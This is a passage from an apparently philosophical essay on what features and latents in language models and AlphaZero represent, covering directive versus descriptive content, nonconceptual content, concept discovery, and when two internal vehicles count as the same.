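|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken; "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's completion is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model says "Sacramento" |

These results support the labels, although Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

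Some output features promote a meaning rather than a particular token. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the same "say large" features contribute in each language, while other features track which language to use. If a "say large" feature has directive content, the French word "grand" may satisfy that content as well as "large" does.

Features can also promote a word well before the model reaches it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two lines. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

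### Input and output scores

The text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature promotes. Lindsey and colleagues found features in late layers that typically activate just before a certain token but make that token *less* likely. One makes "Austin" less likely when "Austin" is the likely next word. Someone who looked only at the text that activates this feature might well label it "say Austin", the opposite of its effect. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes an automatic labelling method that also uses the tokens a feature promotes, and reports that this method is better at identifying "say X" features.

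A label can therefore have two scores. The input score measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, and the output score measures how well it predicts the effect of steering the feature. For the feature that discourages "Austin", the label "say Austin" would have a high input score and a very low output score. The tests of labels discussed earlier mostly measured the input score, so even a perfect result on them would not justify a "say X" label.

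A feature with a low output score may still represent something, and may even have directive content. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these late features regulate the model's confidence. If so, the one for "Austin" might represent the model as too confident in "Austin" and direct later computation to lower that word's probability.

### Assessing harm and refusing

Researchers have found that a model's assessment of whether a request is harmful and its tendency to refuse lie along different directions. This suggests that descriptive and directive roles are at least partly separable. A model that refuses a harmless request may have misrepresented it as harmful, or may have assessed it correctly and refused for some other reason.

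Haiku's features partly fit this picture. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into general "harmful request" features, which in turn feed into refusal features in later layers. When they trained transcoders only on the kind of text used in pre-training, they found very few refusal features. They suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pre-training and that fine-tuning then connects this knowledge to refusal. Artiga would still say that, on Millikan's theory, the "harmful request" features direct something and the refusal features describe something.

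In other cases, a single group of features seems both to describe a situation and to direct a response to it. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and that promote an apology. "Known answer" features suppress them when the question is about a familiar person or topic. The "can't answer" features could plausibly describe the model as lacking the information and direct it to apologise.

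When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made the model decline to answer. If the "can't answer" features have the descriptive content suggested here, their weak activation was a misrepresentation that led the model to guess.

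### Command, prediction or cause

There are at least three ways to interpret a "say Austin" feature, and they differ over what would count as a failure:

| Interpretation | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The model outputs "Austin" | The model outputs something else |
| Prediction | "Austin" is the next token in the text | The text continues differently |
| Mere cause | None | None, though the effect may be weaker than usual |

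None of them implies that a feature promoting "Austin" is wrong whenever Austin is the wrong answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento", which is the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas. A command to say "Sacramento" would still have been satisfied, because the model said it.

If the feature is a command, it must be possible to disobey it. Suppose "Austin" would have a probability of 20% without the feature, and the feature adds 2 to the score for "Austin" before the softmax. The probability rises to about 65%, so a model that samples its answers would still fail to output "Austin" about a third of the time. We could weaken the content to *make "Austin" more likely*, but then the command would be satisfied almost automatically, because the feature raises that score directly.

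The prediction can be false even if the model does everything the feature promotes. During training, the next token comes from text the model did not write, and the sentence about Dallas might continue with "a" and go on to describe a city on the Colorado River. In the same example, the feature lowers the loss by 1.18 when "Austin" comes next and raises it by 0.82 when something else does, so it helps on average if "Austin" follows more than 41% of the time. Training could therefore favour the feature even if its prediction were wrong more often than right, just as selection could favour a frog's visual state that was often wrong about food. The feature might instead represent "Austin" only as *likely*. No single token could then show that it was wrong, and we would have to check how often "Austin" follows when the feature is active.

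When the model generates text, its output becomes the next token, so the command and the prediction succeed or fail together. In this respect, the feature resembles a human intention as Millikan describes it. We therefore can't use generated text to determine whether the feature is a command, a prediction, or both at once, which Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, though the last interpretation is attractive here.

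The third possibility is that the feature has no content. After the last layer, only a fixed matrix multiplication and a softmax remain, and it is doubtful whether these *use* a representation in any interesting sense. The same doubt applies to a nerve signal that makes a muscle contract. Training may have given the feature the function of promoting "Austin", but a function isn't enough for content, since a heart has a function and represents nothing.

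The "rabbit" features are a better candidate for directive content because they do more than raise the score of one token at the next step. They influence earlier words in the line, such as "like", and injecting them can change the structure of the whole line. The model reaches the same ending in different ways, which is easier to explain if later computation uses the features as a specification of how the line should end. It is still somewhat unclear what they specify, because one injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". That ending doesn't meet the specification if the content is the word "rabbit", but it comes close if the content is an animal of that kind.

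### What steering can show

Steering a feature can make a model say something, but this doesn't show that the feature has directive content. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made Haiku say "Sacramento", but the "California" features may describe the state in question rather than instruct the model to say "Sacramento". Other features may then use this description to find the capital. Steering could produce the same kind of result with any descriptive feature that affects the output.

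The Golden Gate Bridge direction is harder to classify. Turning it up made Claude talk about the bridge, which Anthropic (2024) took as a promising sign for its interpretation of the feature, while acknowledging open questions about feature steering. We would expect this effect if the direction were an instruction to mention the bridge, but also if it described the text as being about the bridge, because a model trained to continue text would then write more about the bridge.

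According to the UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the steered model also began to treat the bridge as its own physical form. This fits a false description slightly better than an instruction, since a model could obey an instruction to mention the bridge without claiming to be it. But the evidence is weak, because steering this strong may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with what the direction normally represents.

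Anscombe's list suggests a better test, which is to create a mismatch and see what changes. Suppose a researcher forces the model to begin a line in a way that makes "rabbit" an unlikely ending. If the "rabbit" features fade, they are behaving like a prediction that the model revises to fit the text. If they stay active and the model steers the line so that it still ends in "rabbit", they are behaving more like a plan.

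What a feature represents could depend on where in the text it is active. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected also activates when the word "green" appears in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled. In the poem about the carrot, injecting the feature affected the ending only when they did it at the line break. The same feature may therefore describe a word the model has just read and, at a line break, direct the model to end the next line with that word, just as the same list can be an inventory or a shopping list.

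## Features with no matching human concept

When people find no pattern in what activates a latent, it may represent nothing. It might instead represent something that people can't express, which could mean any of three things:

- People have no word for the content.
- People have no concept of it, so even a long description would not capture it.
- The model represents it without having the concepts needed to state it.

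People can have a concept without having a single word for it. No English word means *left-handed dentist*, but anyone can understand the phrase. Whether the model has concepts is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes theories of vision in which states of the early visual system represent zero-crossings, a mathematical sign of an edge in an image. Vision scientists have a word and a concept for these, but most people who can see have neither. Similarly, the dog unit could represent dogs even if the model has no concept of a dog.

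Researchers sometimes mean something weaker than any of these. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recommends SAEs for finding "unknown" concepts, meaning concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand. For example, a researcher might discover that surprise predicts which headlines people click on, without learning anything new about what surprise is.

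### Addition on a circle

A network that adds numbers provides a clear case of a content that was unexpected but not beyond us. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, much as hours do at 12. They found that it turned each number *a* into waves, called Fourier components:

cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113)

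for a handful of whole numbers *k*. Each *k* places the 113 numbers around a circle in a different order. The network then combined the waves for its two inputs using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives the same result. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so the identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. This is the cosine of 60°, the position of 2. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components at the frequencies the network relied on, its answers got much worse.

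Anyone who knows trigonometry has the concept of the cosine of 28π*a*/113, even though there is no word for it. It is more plausible that the network lacks the concept, because it can add two angles but can't measure the angle at the corner of a room or do anything else we would expect of someone who understood angles.

### Representing without concepts

Philosophers usually accept a constraint on how we describe beliefs, which is that we should use only concepts the believer has. If someone believes that their car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to state the belief in terms of particle physics, even if the physics described the same situation. Content is nonconceptual if it escapes this constraint. Gareth Evans introduced the idea in 1982, and the argument that has attracted most discussion starts from a question he asked about colours:

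1. People can see the difference between two very similar shades, red₂₇ and red₂₉.
2. Most people have no concept of either shade, only the concept *red*.
3. Their experiences of the two shades represent them as different.
4. Therefore an experience can represent something for which the person has no concept.

John McDowell rejected the second premise. Someone looking at red₂₇ can think of it as *that shade*, a concept exactly as fine-grained as the experience. (He later changed the wording to *coloured thus*, after Christopher Peacocke objected to the general concept *shade* (Bermúdez and Cahen 2024, *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*).) Sean Kelly replied that having a concept requires being able to recognise another instance. People can often tell two shades apart side by side but can't say, moments later, which of them they are looking at. Some of McDowell's defenders deny that concepts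 require this ability. But even if they are right, McDowell's argument shows only that people have concepts for everything they see, not that they need those concepts to see it.

Kelly's condition is useful for features because a researcher can always refer to a latent's content as *whatever these passages have in common*, even if the passages have nothing relevant in common. If people who study some of the passages can then recognise new ones, they have probably acquired a concept of something, whether or not they can name it.

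Peacocke's theory of scenario content specifies what an experience represents without using the perceiver's concepts. For each point the perceiver can distinguish, we state whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, colour and brightness. The content is the set of all ways of filling the space around the perceiver that fit this specification, and the experience is correct if the actual surroundings are one of them. Scenario content is the same whether someone sees a figure as a tilted square or as an upright diamond, so Peacocke added another layer of content for properties such as symmetry.

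We could try to specify a unit's content in the same way, as the set of scenes in which its activity would be correct. We wouldn't need a word for the content, but we would still have to decide whether a scene with a wolf belongs in the set. For a language model, it is also unclear what would replace the space around the perceiver.

Philosophers also disagree about whether "nonconceptual" describes a state or its content. Richard Kimberly Heck distinguished the claim that someone can be in a state without having the relevant concepts from the claim that the state has a different kind of content. On the first view, the dog unit's activity and a person's thought that there is a dog could have the same content, though only the thought requires the concept. José Luis Bermúdez objects that we need to explain why thoughts require concepts and perceptions don't, and that a difference in content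 is the natural explanation. Experiments bear most directly on the first claim, because they can show that a network is in a certain state and lacks certain abilities. Concluding that the state has a special kind of content also requires a philosophical argument.

A network might also have no concepts at all. Peacocke argued in 1992 that a system without concepts could not have nonconceptual content, because representing a spatial world requires at least a primitive concept of oneself, but he had changed his mind by 2002. McDowell holds that states below the level of the whole person, such as those in early vision, have content only in an "as if" sense. If he is right, a single direction in a language model seems unlikely to have content in any stronger sense.

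### What recombination would show

To find out whether a model has a concept, we need to know what having one involves. Evans answered with the generality constraint, under which someone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the wolf is hungry must also be able to think that the dog is hungry, because each thought uses two separable abilities. With ten animals and ten properties, 20 abilities are enough for 100 thoughts. A system that stored each thought whole would need 100 separate entries, and learning about one would not help with the others.

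Under the constraint, some impressive abilities do not count as having a concept. Infants expect an object to go on existing behind a screen, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that they may be unable to use the representation behind this expectation outside the specialised system that tracks objects. If so, the representation is not a concept of an object.

The obvious way to test a network is to leave some combinations out of its training data and see whether it can handle them. How much this shows depends on what the data included. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) uses degrees of systematicity that Robert Hadley defined in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences only if its training included every word in every position the grammar allows. It is harder for a system to use "dog" as an object when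 the word appeared only as a subject in training.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) points out that any model that succeeds on new sequences must have learned some parts and some way of combining them. The more interesting question is whether these are the parts and rules we would use. A model could therefore satisfy the generality constraint with concepts that are not ours. It might fail to combine *dog* with *hungry* in some cases because it groups animals and their states differently than we do.

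Success on new sentences also doesn't show that a particular direction is responsible. To test this, a researcher could replace the wolf direction with the dog direction while the model reads "The wolf is hungry", then check whether it answers later questions as if a hungry dog were present. The test would be most informative if the questions were about properties that weren't used to find the direction. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested models against Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts and found that they met several but failed those concerning causality. Even if a model passed, a particular feature might not use the concept. *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough*, a blog post on the perception debate, argues that what matters is whether a state exercises a concept, not whether its owner has one. A model could have the concept of a dog and still have a unit in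 an early layer that responds to dogs without using that concept.

Suppose a direction carries *dog* only in text about dog shows, and adding it to the model's activations on other text has no effect. The direction fails the test because it doesn't provide a general ability to represent dogs. But the generality constraint applies to thinkers rather than to single vehicles, so the model may still have the concept if other directions carry *dog* in other text.

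### Latents that change their topic

Some directions work in many contexts but seem to stand for something different in each. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports examples among latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had often suspected that these "dense" latents were by-products of training the SAE. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the dense latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the model itself.

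Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for someone to buy it. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent in a pair or the other, and a second language model judged which one the resulting text matched. Given examples of what had activated the two latents earlier in the same text, the second model labeled only 4% of cases unclear for this pair. Given examples from other texts, it labeled 71% unclear. Across the 11 pairs on which steering worked best, 2–5% of cases were unclear with examples from the same text and 53–80% with examples from other texts.

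One of these latents fails the recombination test if we label it "healthcare", because it doesn't bring up healthcare in other contexts. It may be more like a demonstrative. The phrase *that shade* picks out different shades on different occasions, and the latent might similarly represent *this topic, not the other one*. That content would combine with almost anything. Sun and colleagues favour a similar reading, in which the latents bind to whatever idea is currently active, but they can't rule out a single general property that is hard to describe.

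### Concepts and proxies for them

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes a more cautious description of what networks learn. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in some tasks, but not in all. A proxy for *dog* might let a network sort photographs and predict "leash", but fail on a slightly different task that depends on the connection between dogs and legs.

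Boge sets a fairly low bar for concepts, so that networks don't fail by definition. He draws partly on Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who discuss Alex, a parrot that could answer questions about the colours and shapes of unfamiliar objects. On their view, having a concept of red requires having concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, that can combine with either colour. Boge doubts that networks meet even this sort of standard, because concepts can keep gaining connections to other concepts, as when biology students gradually learn what epigenetics involves, whereas training a network minimises one fixed loss.

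That argument is less persuasive for a language model than for an image classifier, since learning many connections helps a model predict text about everything from epigenetics to dog shows. Boge himself expected the case for attributing concepts to grow stronger as systems took in more kinds of input. It is also hard to distinguish a proxy from a partly learned concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. We would normally say that she has begun to learn the concept of addition, even though her ability fails in some tasks.

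Boge is mainly concerned with proxies that have no human counterpart. The "Clever Hans problem", named after a horse whose arithmetic depended on unintended cues from people, arises when a network succeeds through a shortcut that won't work elsewhere. In the "Actually Smart Hans problem", the network has found a pattern that does work elsewhere, but no scientist has a concept of it. The network's predictions are reliable, but nobody can learn from them why they are right.

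Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, where a human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. This boundary can move, since *smartphone* was not a human concept a century ago. Adversarial images are one piece of evidence for non-human concepts, because they suggest that classifiers use reliable patterns people ignore. For example, a sweater may have a typical texture that identifies it as well as its shape does. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this kind far outnumber the concepts people use.

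Freiesleben is more sceptical about finding human concepts in single units. A 2017 study matched units in image classifiers to labelled regions of pictures, but it counted an overlap of 4% as a match, and it matched up to 37 units in one network to "airplane". In follow-up work, removing a unit reduced performance on the associated class by only about 8% on average.

Methods designed to find human concepts are badly suited to finding others. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a property they have no concept of. The examples may also fit more than one property. If basketballs are the only orange things in the data, a direction that seems to represent basketballs may instead represent orange. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), a philosophical review of such methods, concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is severely limited.

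### Chess plans from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations corresponded to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ones that didn't. Their procedure avoided the need for labelled examples:

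1. Choose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected and some lines that it rejected. Find a vector *v*, with as few large entries as possible, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the selected and rejected lines.
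3. Find other positions where the same vector separates the selected line from a rejected one. These serve as examples of the candidate concept.
4. Train a much earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Keep the vector only if the examples are teachable. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Try to reconstruct the vector from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on grandmasters' games. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the better reconstruction. This eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining.

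Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving vectors. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles from the same groups. Nobody gave them a name or description for any group.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
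| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

This is close to the test that Kelly's condition suggests. The grandmasters saw a few instances and had to recognise what to do in new ones. But they may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such strong players already look for strange moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the examples with randomly chosen positions, from which it learned much less. The grandmaster study had no such comparison and used only four puzzles per concept.

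It is also uncertain what concept the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. In another from the same group, it pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They add that any description in existing words will make a new idea sound like old ones, so a truly novel concept may need a new term.

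If the teaching worked, AlphaZero's content was only temporarily beyond human concepts. AlphaZero itself may still lack the concept in Evans's sense. A grandmaster who has grasped a new kind of plan can hope that an opponent overlooks it, or wonder whether it would work in another variant of chess. AlphaZero uses its vector only to choose moves, much as the infant uses its representation only to track objects.

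### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for developing new words because people and models have different concepts. These words would teach human concepts to models and models' concepts to people. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

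Both demonstrations use concepts that people already have, so they show that a new word can help us control a model but not that it can teach us something unfamiliar. Having a word for something is also not enough to have a concept of it. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was named "Latent 31,164,353" before anyone had looked at what activated it, and that name contained no information about bridges. To share a concept, users of a new word would have to be able to apply it to new cases and correct one another's mistakes. The grandmasters' improvement is better evidence of a shared concept than a label would have been, even though they never received a word for it.

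### Unnameable content or none

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a language model's states may be "partly or fully alien". The model's training history, the pressures that shaped it and the conditions for its success are all unlike ours. So even though it learned from human text, it may track features of the world that matter for prediction but don't match human categories.

It is reasonable to suggest that some features have content that matches no human concept, but this could protect any claim about content from refutation. Someone who can't find a pattern in what activates a latent can always say that its content is alien. The disjunction problem makes this worse. A common way to exclude contents such as *dog or teapot* is to allow only natural categories, but if "natural" means natural to people, this also rules out alien content. A better approach is to prefer categories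 that explain the network's success on new inputs. A sweater's typical texture meets this standard, and *dog or teapot* probably doesn't.

If a grandmaster or another network can learn the pattern in a latent's activity, that is evidence that the pattern exists. It isn't enough to show that the latent represents something, because a latent's activity is always some function of the input, and a large enough network with enough examples could learn to predict it even if it meant nothing. The evidence is stronger if the learner needs only a few examples and random directions are much harder to learn. We would also need to show that later computation uses the latent.

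A latent's effects can reveal a role that is hard to see from its inputs. Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B activate on text with no obvious pattern and promote mostly rare token fragments, so they may seem to have no content. But when Sun and colleagues ablated one of them, latent 14325, the model's uncertainty about the next token changed far more than when they ablated random latents. The combined activity of this latent and its opposite also correlated strongly with that uncertainty. The latent may adjust the model's confidence without representing anything, or it may be a simple representation of the model's own uncertainty. Shea has argued that the brain's signals of unexpected reward are nonconceptual representations of this self-directed kind, though the philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. In either case, people already have a concept for what the latent affects, but they didn't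 find the match at first because they were looking at the input.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. A mixture could strongly affect the output and still have no content of its own. But if a latent has content that we can't name, some of its activity should count as error, and we may be able to find the errors before we know what the latent represents. For example, a researcher could look for positions where one of AlphaZero's vectors promotes a plan that a deeper search shows to be losing. If further training reduced the vector's activity in those positions but preserved it where the plan works, this would suggest that the earlier activity was an error. A grandmaster might then compare the two sets of positions and work out what the vector had misrepresented.

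## When two vehicles are the same

The claim that a direction represents dogs covers many occasions and often several versions of a model, so we need to know which internal states count as the same vehicle. Suppose further training makes one of AlphaZero's vectors less active where its plan fails. We can call this correcting an error only if the vector is still the same vehicle. Otherwise, training may have replaced one vehicle with another that has its own content.

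### Four criteria

We could count two vehicles as the same if they have:

- the same direction in activation space
- the same inputs that activate them
- the same effect on later computation
- the same origin in training

These can conflict. Suppose a small network holds two numbers for each sentence. The first is 1 if the sentence is about a dog and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is a question and 0 otherwise. A later layer reads them with the weights (3, 0), so a sentence about a dog adds 3 to the score for "leash". Now suppose we change the earlier weights to rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, so that every activation (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*), and we rotate the reading weights too, from (3, 0) to (0, 3).

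| Sentence | Activation before | Activation after | Score for "leash", before and after | Old dog direction, read after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about a dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Question about a dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Other statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Other question | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

The network behaves exactly as before, because rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product. But the dog direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the old and new directions is zero. A probe that still reads the old direction no longer responds to dogs. It responds to questions instead, with the sign reversed.

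This rotation works only where no step acts on each entry separately. If each unit replaced negative values with 0, the rotated network would lose the information about which sentences were questions. We can rotate the residual stream almost freely, but we usually can't rotate the units inside a layer.

For each criterion, there is a case where it alone fails:

| Case | Direction | Inputs | Effect | Origin |
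|---|---|---|---|---|
| The space rotates and the weights compensate | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning makes the dog direction respond to wolves too | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning makes later layers ignore the dog direction | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| An exact copy of the network forms by chance | Same | Same | Same | Different |

An etiological theorist would say that the dog direction in the chance-built copy represents nothing. It is still the same vehicle as the dog direction in the original, just as the printed word "gift" is the same string of letters in English, where it means a present, and in German, where it means poison.

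### Comparing two dictionaries

When two SAEs are trained on the same activations, researchers have to work out which latents in one correspond to which in the other. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) turned three of the criteria into measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the latents' directions. Activation similarity is 1 if the latents' activities are always proportional and 0 if they are never active together. Causal similarity compares how the output changes when each latent is removed.

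Decoder similarity and activation similarity can provably vary independently, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, each SAE might have two latents with the same decoder direction for dogs, one active on dogs indoors and the other on dogs outdoors. The indoor latent in one SAE and the outdoor latent in the other then have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

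If later computation is linear, causal similarity follows from the other facts:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(*Jd*₁, *Jd*₂)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the latents' directions, and the matrix *J* converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect. If a later layer adds the two entries of an activation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise the total by 1. The indoor and outdoor latents have a causal similarity of 0, even though steering with either would change the output in the same way. "Same effect" can therefore mean the same effect on the same occasions, or the same effect whenever a researcher activates the latents.

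Most studies of real SAEs compare directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward networks, shared only 30% of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to see which latents recur. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few were close to the average. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

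The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. But the unstable latents were not just noise, because taken together, those from one SAE covered much the same part of activation space as those from another. The vehicle may therefore be that whole region, in which case a label for one unstable latent describes how a particular SAE divided it.

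The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents, using a method they call stitching:

1. Add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one.
2. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed.
3. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had this information and the sum now includes it twice. Remove the smaller SAE's similar latents, so that the new one replaces them.

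Larger SAEs had latents of both kinds. Some replaced several latents at once, and Leask and colleagues explain that training might favour this because fewer latents need to activate. To describe three shapes in three colours, an SAE could use three latents for the colours and three for the shapes, so a blue square would activate two. With nine latents, it could have one for every combination, and a blue square would activate only one. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's latent directions, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

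Comparing activations instead of directions makes sameness a matter of degree. In a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents from different SAEs that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". When they matched the whole dictionaries, weighting each latent by its average squared activity, almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. The comparison also depends on the text. The same SAEs for this model matched each other slightly better on stories about animals than on stories about families.

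The design of an SAE can also make a latent inactive. Bolik and colleagues note that some SAEs allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, so a new latent can become active only if another turns off. The dog latent might then turn off when a sentence mentions more things, even if the language model's own dog direction is still there.

### What processing treats alike

To decide whether the Einstein latent is one vehicle or a combination of several, it seems natural to look at what later layers do with it. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposed a general account of this kind. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, lists the four conditions that Shea set for a way of sorting a network's states into vehicles:

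- It captures a property of the mechanism by which the network does its task.
- It ignores the details of individual weights and activation patterns.
- Different networks trained on the same task can share it.
- It helps to explain how a network gets new examples right.

Shea's candidates for vehicles are clusters of activation patterns. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, the patterns for vowels formed one broad group and those for consonants another. Patterns that are close together have similar effects on the next layer, so the network can apply what it learned from old words to new ones. On this view, two patterns in the same cluster are the same vehicle because later processing treats them alike. The rotated network also has the same vehicles as the original, since the weights that act on the clusters have moved with them.

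*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* distinguishes a vehicle from its realizers, the physical states that play its role. Two realizers belong to the same vehicle if they are alike in the properties that the system's mechanisms respond to. The paper uses this to criticise the philosopher Robert Rupert's argument that the sheer number of vehicles can explain behaviour. In one of his examples, people are more likely to report seeing a face when more face representations are active in a certain part of the brain. The paper argues that these states could add up in this way only by doing the same job, which would make them many realizers of one vehicle. Similarly, the 131,000 latents of an SAE need not correspond to 131,000 vehicles. If later layers treated the indoor and outdoor dog latents in the same way, the two would count as one vehicle.

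Almost any change in an activation changes the output probabilities a little, so "treats alike" can't mean that processing treats the patterns *exactly* alike. We need to know which differences matter, and this may depend on what the system is for. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, illustrates this with a device that takes two sets of shapes. Suppose the first set has 2 shapes with a total area of 6, and the second has 3 with a total area of 9. The device cuts each shape in the first set into 3 parts and each shape in the second into 2, which gives 6 pieces from each set. It then merges the pieces in pairs to produce 6 shapes with a total area of 15.

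The device has multiplied the numbers of shapes (2 × 3 = 6) and added the areas (6 + 9 = 15). If a school uses it to teach multiplication, a shape with an area of 2 and one with an area of 2.1 are the same vehicle. If a printer uses it to estimate how much ink two patterns need, those two shapes are different vehicles, and the boundaries between shapes don't matter. Shea concludes that the environment partly determines how a system divides into vehicles, although the properties that distinguish the vehicles are still internal.

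Whether two activations count as the same vehicle can depend on how the model is used, which makes it harder to identify the vehicles first and look for their contents afterwards. In a chatbot that answers factual questions, a small shift in an activation might count as noise because the answer stays the same. In a system that uses the model's exact probabilities to set insurance prices, the same shift might produce a different vehicle.

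### Layers and tokens

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes is still there several layers later unless something cancels it. This makes cosine similarity somewhat useful for matching latents between layers, and researchers often use it this way. But a direction can persist after the model stops using it. In the image models that count objects, for example, the count can still be read from the final layer, where it is unused. By the criterion of same effect, a direction in the final layer may be a different vehicle from the same direction ten layers earlier, or not a vehicle at all.

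Models also move information between tokens. Suppose the text is "Rex is a dog. He needs a". The model might store the information that Rex is a dog at the word "dog", but it needs this information at the final "a" to predict "leash". An attention head can copy it across by adding

*αWh*

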